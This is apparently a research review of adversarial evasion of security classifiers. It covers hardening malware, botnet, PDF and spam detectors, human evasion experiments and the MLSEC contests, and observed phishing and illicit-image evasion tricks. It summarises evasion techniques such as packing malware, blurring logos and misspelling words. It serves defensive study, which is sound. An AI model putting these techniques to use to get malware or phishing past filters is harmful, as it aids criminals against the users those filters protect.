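| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% |

Hardening with unrealistic examples worked as well as hardening with realistic ones for botnets, about half as well for film reviews, and not at all for malware. The malware gain of 0.58 percentage points is about six of the roughly 1,070 programs in the test. Hardening with two versions of MoEvA2, one of which followed known rules of the Windows file format, made the detector slightly worse than it was with no hardening.

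The botnet result is weaker evidence than it looks. FENCE is itself a feature-space attack, and nobody sent the altered traffic over a network, so the test shows only that one gradient attack can stand in for another. A detector that flagged all traffic would also have a robust accuracy of 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the ROC AUC hardly changed after hardening with PGD, but ROC AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so false alarms could still have jumped at the threshold they used.

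For text, it is debatable which attack is realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues classify TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, as realistic because it is meant to satisfy four requirements set by Morris and colleagues. But the judges used by Morris and colleagues found that it often didn't. Dyrmishi and colleagues call misspellings unrealistic because a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of them. Spammers do misspell words, though, so for a spam filter the labels could reasonably be swapped. With the labels swapped, the conclusion would be that training on synonyms can't fully replace training on misspellings, but nobody tested that.

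### Direction, size and coverage

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by the direction and size of the changes. They measure direction by the cosine, as in the similarity checks for synonyms. On the toy spam filter, deleting only "free" and deleting both "free" and "winner" are changes with a cosine of 0.71. For size, they divide the distance between the original x and the altered version x′ by the distance between x and b, the nearest example that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker is aiming for:

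size = D(x, x′) / D(x, b).

The changes made by unrealistic and realistic attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 for the three botnets but 0.39 for malware. For malware, the average size of the change was 0.02 for the unrealistic attack, PGD, and 42.26 for the realistic one, AIMED. This suggests that PGD taught the detector about programs very close to known malware, while AIMED produced programs much further away.

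This is plausible, but the measurements fit it only loosely. Misspellings gave only partial protection for text, even though the cosines were 0.89 and 0.92, as high as for botnets, and the changes were nearly equal in size. For the Neris botnet, the protection was complete, although FENCE's changes were four times as large as PGD's. Dyrmishi and colleagues also explain the text result by saying that TextFooler's examples were more spread out and so covered more of the space. But their measure of spread is a sum over examples, so an attack that succeeds more often gets a higher score even if its examples are no further apart.

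The 0.39 is also suspicious because all three unrealistic malware attacks had this average and the same standard deviation, although PGD altered nearly every feature and the two versions of MoEvA2 altered only the byte-frequency features. That would be a strange coincidence if the cosine compared the changes, but unsurprising if it compared the altered vectors themselves, since all three attacks started from the same vectors and barely changed them. The description of the method allows either reading.

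A list of the features each attack changed is easier to interpret. On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one attack removed the weakness that the other exploited. AIMED often changed features that record which Windows functions a program imports, but MoEvA2 did not. Training on MoEvA2's vectors could therefore do nothing to prepare the detector for the changes AIMED would make, even if those vectors satisfied every rule the researchers had written.

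Training on more examples from the same attack didn't help either. Raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no effect, and neither did quadrupling the training on misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. Their tests support this for more examples from the same attack, but a different unrealistic attack might still work.

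### Features an attacker has to keep

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found such an attack for malicious PDF documents. Their realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and runs each version in a test environment to check that it is still malicious. Their feature-space attack looks for the vector x′ that minimises

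f(x′) + λ c(x, x′),

where f is the detector's score, c measures how much the vector has changed, and λ sets how much the attacker minds changing it. They hardened detectors by attacking them, adding the evasive examples to the training data, retraining, and repeating until the attack found nothing new or reached a set number of rounds.

The feature-space attack can evade detection by removing whatever makes the PDF dangerous. Suppose a detector adds 3 to a document's score for a script that runs when the document opens, subtracts 1 for each of three common harmless components, and subtracts a constant 0.5. A malicious PDF with the script and none of the components scores 2.5. Deleting the script is the smallest change that evades the detector, bringing the score to −0.5, but it also makes the document harmless. Training on this example teaches the detector to flag PDFs for lacking a script.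 A real attacker would keep the script and add all three harmless components, which also gives −0.5, but the detector hasn't been trained on that version.

Tong and colleagues therefore identify conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious behaviour. Their improved attack must leave these features unchanged. The detector SL2013 and its successor, Hidost, record which structural paths a PDF contains, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens. An automatic procedure found only 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087 and 7 among Hidost's 961.

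The features that best separate malicious from harmless files aren't always conserved. A missing author name, for example, may be a good sign of malware, but an attacker can easily fill it in. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved.

This table shows the percentage of 100 malicious PDFs for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version:

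| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space attack | Same, conserved features fixed | EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |

Holding a handful of features fixed closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. It also reduced the noticeable harm that plain feature-space hardening had done to ordinary detection at low false positive rates. PDFRate, which uses a document's content and metadata, didn't need the correction. A version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features completely resisted EvadeML without hardening, so the choice of features can matter as much as the choice of training attack.

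Guessing the conserved features is risky. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 resisted every attack, while Hidost resisted only 53% of them. The researchers also suggest that having a link or an attachment could be a conserved feature in spam. That makes sense for phishing emails that rely on a link, but a scammer who only wants a reply needs neither.

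### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why feature-space hardening did nothing for Windows malware detection but helped a great deal with PDF malware. Tong and colleagues' attack had no fixed limit on the size of a change and balanced lowering the detector's score against keeping the change small, whereas the feature-space attacks on Windows malware made only tiny changes. Tong and colleagues also attacked the retrained detector again in each round, while Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained theirs once. PGD was at a further disadvantage because it needs gradients, which the Windows detector (a random forest) doesn't provide, so the researchers computed its examples on a separate neural network.

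MoEvA2 was also constrained, but mainly to keep its vectors consistent with the file format, whereas conserved features tie the attack to the malware's purpose. It would be informative to run Tong and colleagues' whole procedure on the Windows detector. Until somebody does, the results are compatible with the modest conclusion that feature-space examples help when they include the kinds of change a real attacker would make.

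### Hardened on one attack, tested on another

The Windows detector hardened on AIMED reached 95.24% against AIMED. Testing the detector on the same attack it trained on favours the realistic side of the comparison. The text comparison is fairer because those classifiers trained on TextFooler and were tested on PWWS, though both attacks use synonyms.

Tong and colleagues show how large this advantage can be. Their detectors hardened on EvadeML often failed against other attacks. In most cases, these detectors stopped none of the attacks from MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files, while detectors hardened with conserved features stopped all of them. However, MalGAN's output was never built into real PDFs, so in this test feature-space training defeated a feature-space attack. Reverse Mimicry provides better evidence because it produces real files, by hiding malicious code in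 a harmless document. It also defeated most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML, and those hardened with conserved features generally did better.

Feature-space training doesn't always transfer so well. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested a Windows detector that treats a program as an image, using PGD on the image and MalGuise on the program itself. These are average results over five months, with the most successful PGD-hardened version in the middle row:

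| Hardened on | PGD success rate | MalGuise success rate | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Neither kind of hardening gave reliable protection against the other attack. The fall from 12.9% to 10.2% is small compared with the variation between months, and some other PGD-hardened versions did worse than the original detector. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes a few places in the program, so the two attacks have little in common. But MalGuise rarely succeeded even without hardening, so PGD training had little room to help.

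Protection can fail even against a stronger version of the same attack. PGD succeeded 76% to 100% of the time when it could make changes four times as large as those in training. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that hardening Gmail's file-type classifier helped when the attacker could change about five bytes, but attacks that changed more bytes still got through. In network intrusion detection, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that hardening cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%, though results varied by attack.

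Rullo got good results from Phantomware's synthetic vectors. The software makes them by shifting the vectors of harmless files towards a malware family, the reverse of an ordinary evasion attack. When MalConv was trained with 50 such vectors per family, its detection rate on each family's newest real files rose from 89% to 98% overall. Generating the vectors took about six minutes per family, compared with about 11 hours for 11 attacks that alter files, and detectors trained on the vectors did at least as well as those trained on the altered files in nearly every family. But the false positive rate rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8%. Lowering the detection threshold might have worked as well, and Rullo doesn't compare the detectors at equal false positive rates. The hardened detector also caught 96% of altered files, but those files had been made to evade the original MalConv, so the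 test doesn't show how well the hardened one would resist an attacker who targets it directly.

The variety of training examples seems to matter more than their number. Using 500 synthetic vectors instead of 50 made little difference. For one malware family, Vflooder, training on 49 altered files from one attack let the detector catch 4 of 10 new files, while training on 5 files from another attack let it catch all 10.

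The Android experiments in *REPLICANT* point the same way. The researchers hardened seven detectors on their own attack and on the greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, both with full access to the detector:

| Hardened on | REPLICANT's success rate | Greedy attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT gave better protection even against the greedy attack. The researchers attribute this to the variety of examples REPLICANT produces while it is still learning, whereas the greedy attack keeps choosing from a small set of changes. But training on REPLICANT also lowered the average F1 score on the first month of unaltered apps from 0.80 to 0.75, while training on the greedy attack lowered it to 0.77.

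Both attacks chose from the same list of code transplants, so the detectors faced a new way of choosing changes but no new kinds of change. The researchers then hardened the detectors using only half of the list. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when it could use the whole list.

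## Experiments and contests with human attackers

A detector hardened by training on simulated attacks remains exposed to any change its designers left out of those attacks. Attack software makes only the kinds of change that somebody programmed into it, but people can think of others. Researchers have therefore paid people to get spam past a filter, and companies have offered prizes for getting phishing pages and malware past detectors.

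### Spam edited by paid workers

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They completed 482 tasks, one or two each. In each task, the worker edited one of ten spam or phishing emails and submitted it up to 20 times to a naive Bayes filter trained on TREC mail. The filter used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate before any attack.

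After each attempt, the worker immediately saw whether the filter had blocked the email. A blocked email scored 0. Otherwise the score depended on how much the worker had changed:

r = 100 × e^(−1.5c),

where c is the cost of the changes. The paper's example screen shows a score of 57, which corresponds to a c of about 0.37, so c was evidently a scaled figure and not a whole number of words. Workers earned $1 plus 4 cents per point of their best score, so the most they could earn was $5.

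Ke and colleagues randomly varied the definition of c and the filter's reliability without telling the workers. In some tasks c counted every changed word, while in others it excluded synonyms and changes of one or two letters, as in Li and Vorobeychik's earlier theory. In some tasks the filter also reversed 10% of its verdicts at random.

The filter blocked 77% of attempts when its verdicts were accurate and 82% when it reversed some of them. The average score, rescaled to allow for easier and harder emails, fell from 26.87 to 20.29. The small rise from 77% to 82% hides a larger effect. Most verdicts were "blocked", so reversing a tenth of them should have let more emails through. If the workers had edited as well as before, they would have seen

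0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 23% = 72%

of their emails blocked. If the 82% counts the verdicts they saw, the filter must have judged about 90% of their emails to be spam before any reversals. The false feedback had evidently misled them. After a reversed verdict, the odds that the filter would block the next email were more than 20 times as high.

Ke and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of such noise to real filters, though they warn that it lowers accuracy. At the level they tested, it would block about a tenth of legitimate mail, which few users would accept. A spammer with many attempts could also get around the noise by sending the same email three times and going by the majority verdict. If the filter decides afresh each time whether to reverse its verdict, the majority will match the original verdict 97% of the time. Workers with only 20 attempts could rarely use three on the same email.

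### Misspellings and synonyms

Character substitutions made up over 45% of the workers' edits, and synonyms less than 3%. Some of the character substitutions were probably accidental, because many ordinary words differ by only a letter or two and the count didn't separate misspelled words from new ones. But over 22% of the two-character substitutions produced words that aren't in the dictionary, which suggests that people were misspelling on purpose. Even if nine in ten of the character substitutions were accidental, deliberate misspellings would still outnumber synonyms.

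This conflicts with the labels in Dyrmishi and colleagues' hardening study, which treats synonyms as the realistic attack on text and misspellings as the unrealistic one. Their labels concern feasibility, while Ke and colleagues counted what people did when they wanted to get past a filter. A designer who took "realistic" to mean "what attackers do" would harden a spam filter against synonyms and neglect misspellings, which people used far more often.

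The experiment may exaggerate how much spammers misspell, because nobody had to read the edited emails and workers lost nothing by making them look ridiculous. Real phishers have a reason to avoid typos, which gave phishing pages away in Yuan and colleagues' study. However, neither scoring rule favoured misspellings over synonyms, so the workers probably chose misspellings because they were easier to think of.

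The workers also did worse on emails in which a larger share of the words were features of the filter. In Ke and colleagues' statistical model, an increase of 10 percentage points in that share roughly doubled the odds of being blocked. This supports Li and Vorobeychik's argument that discarding features helps attackers, although the evidence comes from only ten emails, which also differ in other ways.

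Workers spent more time on their next attempt when their score had just improved, and less after several blocks in a row. In most theoretical models, attackers never get discouraged. A filter that blocks every attempt may therefore discourage spammers, a benefit those models leave out.

### A simulated attacker fitted to people

Ke and colleagues used the workers' edits to build a simulated attacker. For each word the filter uses, a small classifier predicts whether the attacker will change that word in the next attempt. Its inputs are the previous two versions of the email, the last score, whether the filter blocked the email, and the worker's demographic details. If the attacker deletes a word, another classifier predicts whether a substitute will replace it. Starting from the original email, the software applies these predictions repeatedly to produce a series of attempts.

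| Filter's verdicts | Cost of changes | Workers' average score | Simulated average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | every changed word counts | 24.02 | 28.63 |
| Accurate | substitutions free | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| Accurate | both | 26.87 | 29.94 |
| 10% reversed | every changed word counts | 19.98 | 20.51 |
| 10% reversed | substitutions free | 20.58 | 21.08 |
| 10% reversed | both | 20.29 | 20.75 |

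The simulated attacker's average score was 11% too high with accurate verdicts and 2% too high with reversed ones. Its averages put the four conditions in the correct order, but with accurate verdicts it gained only half as much from free substitutions as the workers did. The individual predictions were over 97% accurate, but always predicting "no change" would also be very accurate if most words stay the same between attempts. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone isn't enough, so they also compared the average scores.

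This is a better basis for a simulated attacker than a cost function chosen for convenience. But they fitted the attacker to one filter and ten emails and compared it with results from the same experiment, so it may not predict what people would do against a different filter.

It is also a model of Mechanical Turk workers, because Ke and colleagues couldn't recruit enough spammers. Professional spammers have more practice and more than four dollars at stake, so they would probably fail less than 77% of the time with the same feedback. But spammers rarely get an instant, clear verdict on every email. The experiment also assumed that people evade filters mostly by hand, because the researchers knew of no general-purpose evasion tool in 2016. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the failure rates, because the experiment assigned workers to conditions at random.

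### The phishing contest of 2021

People who enter contests are usually more skilled than paid workers. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) ran every year from 2019 to 2022. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), contestants in the phishing track received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors. A page earned a point for each detector that gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, as long as its screenshot stayed exactly the same. Contestants could submit pages as often as they liked and see the resulting probabilities, but the number of queries decided ties.

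Four of the nine entrants got all 70 points. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission dates from the organisers:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two Kaspersky employees) | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 (Ryan Reeves) | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

The winners used the fewest queries but finished last, on the final day. Reeves used nearly twice as many and finished a month earlier. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages. The security company Kaspersky says its team first considered training copies of the detectors and attacking those, but that this would have taken too many queries to beat the leader's 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the team made its first submission ten days before anyone had finished with 343. Either way, later finishers could see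 on the public leaderboard how many queries they had to beat.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts leave out human time and expertise. By their reckoning, two people took 42 days to win, and one person took 12 days to come third. The winners therefore used seven times as many person-days, though Apruzzese and colleagues give the ratio as eight. These are calendar days, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The contest shows that a ranking by queries can differ from a ranking by time, but it doesn't show how much effort each attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues also found that none of the 88 research papers they reviewed included human effort in what an attack requires.

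Suppose each query costs an attacker one cent. The fourth-placed team's 9,662 extra queries would then cost about $97, so avoiding them would be worthwhile only if it took an expert no more than an hour or two. If every query risked exposing the attack, saving queries could be worth weeks of work. Making many queries doesn't guarantee success, though, as the last-placed entrant made 110,222 and scored 3 points.

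The seven detectors were fairly similar. CUJO AI gave them all the same features but limited the values of more features in each successive model, to make them harder to fool. Each published solution stored the phishing page in disguised form among harmless content and rebuilt it when a browser loaded the page. Kaspersky's team borrowed the idea from real phishing pages they had seen in their work. They point out that real products don't rely on a page's code alone, so a product that examined the loaded page might have caught these entries.

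The 2022 phishing track had eight detectors. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), Biagio Montaruli won, and his laboratory attack on phishing detectors appeared the following year. The contests and the research papers therefore involve some of the same people.

### The malware tracks

Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the first contest, in 2019. Contestants altered 50 malicious Windows files to evade three detectors whose code and parameters they could see. From 2020 they could also submit their own detectors, which other contestants attacked without seeing the code or parameters. A detector had to respond within five seconds, have a false positive rate below 1% and catch at least 90% of ordinary malware. Altered files had to behave like the originals when run in a sealed test environment.

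The rule that submitted files must still work decided the 2020 contest. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that Reeves took the lead in the final hours and the organisers declared him the winner. They then discovered that for five days a bug had made their system accept every file as working, including files that crashed. After they corrected the results, first place went to a team from Brazil's Federal University of Paraná.

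*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes how that team won. Adding harmless text and random data to the files earned only 44 of the 150 points. Hiding each malicious file inside another program defeated the first detector. To defeat the other two, the team made that program resemble ordinary software and encoded the hidden file. They used 741 queries, but they already knew one detector from 2019 and had built another themselves. According to the team's blog at the Federal University of Paraná, they used their own test environment to check whether altered files worked, so the contest's counts don't include those checks.

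The team's own detector did much worse when attackers could adapt to it. It caught 89% of 594 altered files left over from 2019 before the contest, but during the contest the team got all 50 new files past it.

The best defence of 2020 had a similar result. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes this system, which combines several classifiers with a component that responds to repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted during the contest, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, but the Paraná team still got every file past it. Both results are possible because the 77% covers all attempts, including many clumsy ones, and an attacker needs only one success per file.

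In 2021, for the first time, nobody got a perfect score. These are some of the results from Ceschin and Botacin (2021), in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition*:

| Place | Points out of 300 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ceschin and Botacin) | 196 | 600 |
| 2 | 167 | 3,004 |
| 3 | 114 | 55,701 |
| 6 | 86 | 14,981 |
| 7 | 74 | 534 |

CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the top detectors let through less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. The third-placed contestant made about 64% of the queries in Ceschin and Botacin's full table, so that percentage mostly reflects that contestant's failed attempts.

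The winning detector, also by Ceschin and Botacin, may have succeeded partly by flagging too much. It had met the 1% limit on false positives in the organisers' test, but when Kaspersky's malware team gave it familiar harmless programs, including several that come with Windows, it flagged most of them. Kaspersky suspects that the organisers' harmless test files came from EMBER, the dataset many contestants had probably trained on, which would be a form of source leakage.

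The same Kaspersky team began with a gradient-based attack. It made the team's own detectors, trained on EMBER, much less likely to classify the files as malware, but five of the contest's six detectors still caught them. The team then replaced parts of the malicious files with parts that looked harmless, and reached about 180 points before anyone checked whether the files worked. Many didn't work in the contest's test environment, so the team lost about half of those points and finished sixth with 86. The team attributes some of the failures to differences between that environment and its own.

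### The Android contest of 2025

In the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, people built the detectors and software attacked them. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues (2025), wanted to compare detectors "in a realistic setting". *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the three tracks. One used a feature-space attack that could change up to 100 features, with unlimited access to the detector's scores. Another altered real apps without any information about the detector or its features. The third measured concept drift, using the area under time (AUT) for apps from 2020 to 2022. Contestants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the two attack tracks required a false positive rate of 1% or less.

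| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | Feature-space attack | Altered apps | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |

DeepTrust won the first track. Its developers ran the altered-apps test themselves but did not enter that track, so the best official result there was C-PCT's 35.8%. C-PCT came last in the drift track and caught almost nothing under the feature-space attack. Drebin, the oldest of these detectors, handled drift best but did worst under both attacks. A company's choice of detector would therefore depend on which track it considered realistic.

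DeepTrust passes an app through two hardened neural networks in sequence, only one of which supplies the final score. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this makes the score hard for an attacker to follow. That may explain why altering the apps hardly reduced detection, but it doesn't show that evasive versions are rare. An attacker who knew about the sequence could try to fool each network in turn. The researchers also tuned their networks using feature-space attacks with up to 100 changes, similar to the contest's attack. No human contestant had the job of finding a different attack, whereas the Paraná team did in 2020.

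### Points and profits

MLSEC checks feasibility better than many papers do, because files that stop working score no points. It is a less reliable guide to how much effort real attackers make and how they behave, because its rules influence both. When the organisers began breaking ties in favour of whoever used fewer queries in 2020, they noticed that participants submitted files much more slowly and seemed cautious. A criminal who can test files privately on an installed antivirus product doesn't have that reason to limit queries.

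Contestants also have different incentives from criminals. Mosquera, in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, says he entered in his free time as a personal challenge. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) offered a bonus prize for using the company's attack tool. The 2020 rules required winners to publish their methods, which a criminal would want to keep secret while they still worked. Unlike criminals, contestants don't risk arrest.

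Some contest rules make evasion harder than it is for real attackers. Contestants lose the point if a phishing page's screenshot changes at all, although a real phisher can redesign the page as long as visitors still believe it. Contestants also have to work with the 50 malware files provided, while a malware author can replace a file that detectors recognise. The results also come from unusually capable people, since about 60 people registered in 2020 and only five got any working malware past a detector.

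A criminal might not bother with the winners' methods, because a simpler one can evade more products. CUJO AI uploaded ten of the 2020 files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of products flagged the originals, 62% flagged the winning team's versions, and 53% flagged versions that CUJO AI had made by repackaging the originals with an ordinary archiving program.

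## Observations of real attackers and deployed filters

Evidence on whether criminals settle for simpler methods has to come from security companies and online platforms, because contests can't provide it. These companies and platforms record attacks by people who make money from them, but their records rarely show how an attacker came up with a change, and they leave out attacks nobody noticed.

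### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector, which runs several image classifiers on a web page to look for logos, compare the page with known sites and find login forms. If the score is clear, the detector classifies the page automatically. Otherwise, it passes the page to human analysts.

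In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues considered only the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, and found 9,174 pages that the detector had been unsure about. They had to look through about 4,600 screenshots to find 100 pages that somebody might have altered to fool it. The other 98% were simply unlike the training data, for example because a site had a new logo.

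Two of the researchers then worked out which tricks the 100 pages used:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
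| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so a typical page used one or two tricks. Blurring, cropping and stretching make it harder for software to read the company's name in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on methods that take little effort and are unlikely to come from gradient calculations.

An outsider would also struggle to run a query-based attack on this detector. To get one yes-or-no answer, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the phishing page and wait an unknown time to see whether the company added it to a blocklist. The laboratory attack by Montaruli and colleagues needed about 30 numerical scores per page.

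The 9,174 pages received unsure verdicts, which are not misses, and only 100 of the roughly 4,600 examined looked like deliberate evasion. Later papers have made the pages sound more alarming than that. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) refers to more than 9,000 "evasions" in a month, and the 2024 user study by Yuan and colleagues calls them false negatives.

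### What the doubtful pages leave out

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* overstates the evidence. In the text, Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain, because only the attacker knows how a page was made. On a slide from their 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The main problem is where the pages came from. Draganovic and colleagues describe a detector of similar design at a company they call Sigma. It blocks pages with a high phishing score, treats pages with a low score as harmless, and sends the rest to analysts. A phishing page that completely evades such a detector gets a low score, so analysts never see it.

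Suppose phishers put up 1,000 altered pages. On 900 of them, the logo is blurred. The detector blocks 600 of these, sends 250 uncertain cases to analysts and confidently passes 50. Skilled attackers optimised the other 100 pages against a copy of the detector, and the detector confidently passes them all. The analysts then see 250 pages with blurred logos and no optimised pages, although optimised pages make up two thirds of the 150 that the detector passed.

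The bias depends on the attacker's goal. Pages whose scores have been pushed as low as possible don't appear in the queue. But an attacker who makes the smallest change that works produces a page just past the detector's threshold, where the doubtful pages are, so the sample could have included some optimised attacks.

But the researchers might not have recognised pages altered by gradient-based attacks. They chose the 100 pages by judging from screenshots whether each could be an attack. Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers often make changes too small to see, so an altered page would have looked like an ordinary phishing page. Even if the researchers could have identified every altered page, finding none among 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

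*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It gives this as a reason to prefer a cheap defence to expensive ones, and a company with a limited budget could sensibly do the same. However, a hundred phishing pages are poor evidence about attacks on network traffic, which leave different traces and are carried out by different people.

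A company could reduce the bias by collecting pages that its detector passed with a low score but that users or other companies later reported as phishing. EMBER2024's challenge set is a similar collection for malware. Such a collection would still miss any attack that nobody reported.

### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook fights spam. One of them, David Freeman, worked at its parent company, Meta. A spammer who wants to post an image with a link has to get past four layers of defence:

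1. Automation: is a script carrying out the action?
2. Access: did the sender obtain the account or permission legitimately?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a normal user's, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
4. Application: does the content itself break the rules?

Most research on evasion concerns only the last layer, where a classifier judges the content. The layers combine simple and deep machine learning with hand-written rules, and some checks in the first three may not need machine learning. The layers also share information, so if an account looks suspicious at the second layer but the evidence is inconclusive, the third can limit how often that account may post.

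A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle to check that the user is human, or wait before responding, and its response to the same post can vary. An attacker who sends many slightly different posts to learn how the classifier works will probably trigger the first layer, which is meant to stop rapid automated requests.

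As an invented example, suppose that each of the four layers stops 80% of the spam that reaches it, whatever the other layers do. Then 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the spam gets through all four. If an attacker finds a way to fool the content classifier every time, the share rises to 0.2³ = 0.8%. In a laboratory test of the classifier alone, the attack would succeed every time, but the full system would still stop more than 99% of the spam. Apruzzese and colleagues don't publish the real figures for any layer. Their account is good evidence of how Facebook's defence works, but little evidence of how well it works or what spammers try.

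Freeman and his colleagues expect most spammers to post in bulk, because few people buy fake sunglasses and a single post earns very little. Bulk posting makes an account stand out, while a patient spammer who imitates a normal user is harder to catch. Freeman and his colleagues accept that the third layer will miss some patient spammers, since the effort rarely pays. That reasoning works for fake sunglasses, but a criminal who hopes to empty one company's bank account could still profit after spending weeks on a few messages.

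Other services give attackers more feedback than Facebook does. A spammer can open an account with a large email provider, send test messages to it and see which reach the inbox. Facebook's design therefore doesn't show how much access attackers have to spam filters in general.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

The clearest field evidence of deliberate evasion comes from pornographic images that advertise illegal products and services on social media. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about 4.04 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Their software kept images with text or a QR code, found the people in each image, and checked those regions separately for explicit content. It then ran four widely used detectors, including Google's and Yahoo's, on each whole image and kept the images that at least one detector missed.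 This produced more than 4,000 confirmed images, about one in a thousand of those collected.

The advertisers had added noise or textures, blurred the images or covered parts of them. Some had converted photographs to grey, apparently because detectors often look for skin colours. One image showed different content on a white background than on a black one. Some advertisers disguised their contact details with slang, emojis or similar-sounding words, so that text-reading software wouldn't recognise them. Anyone can see these distortions, but the images still attract the intended customers.

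Yuan, Tang and colleagues report that 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors, but their sample included only images that had already fooled at least one. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the advertisers' alterations succeeded. For example, if advertisers had altered 10,000 images and all four detectors had caught the same 6,000, the sample would contain the other 4,000. About 1,420 of those would have passed all four detectors, which is 14% of the original 10,000. The sample also excludes images that the platforms removed before the researchers could collect them.

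The study provides better evidence of intent than the phishing pages do. A phisher may use a blurry logo because it was the only copy available, but there is little reason to cover an advertisement in noise except to get it past a filter. The study doesn't show how the advertisers chose their distortions. They could have uploaded several versions and reused whichever got through, a form of optimisation that needs no gradients or knowledge of the classifier.

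They also had to get past defences that don't look at images. Of the 3,552 accounts that spread the images, 1,676 were hijacked legitimate accounts. One campaign used 1,325 images to promote at least seven apps. Some advertisers replaced the contact details in other people's images with their own, so a person who posts an evasive image may not know how to make one.

### Giving the classifier nothing to work with

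A phisher can also leave out whatever a detector looks for. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a Korean page with fields for an email address and password and a warning about a restricted account, but no company name or logo. Detectors that match logos caught between 0% and about 12% of such pages, while the paper's own system caught 56%. Apruzzese and colleagues had found pages without logos in 2022, so the trick still worked about four years later. Other scammers use Google Forms, whose trusted web address gets their forms past checks of a site's reputation.

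Some phishing pages never reach the classifier. *PhishLumos* (2025) tested detectors on 103 phishing campaigns that analysts at Japan's national cyber security response team had confirmed. Automated scanners could load the phishing content in only 18 of them. Phishpedia, a detector that recognises logos, caught 15 of those 18 but only one of the other 85. ChatPhishDetector, which uses a language model, caught all of the 18 and 29 of the other 85.

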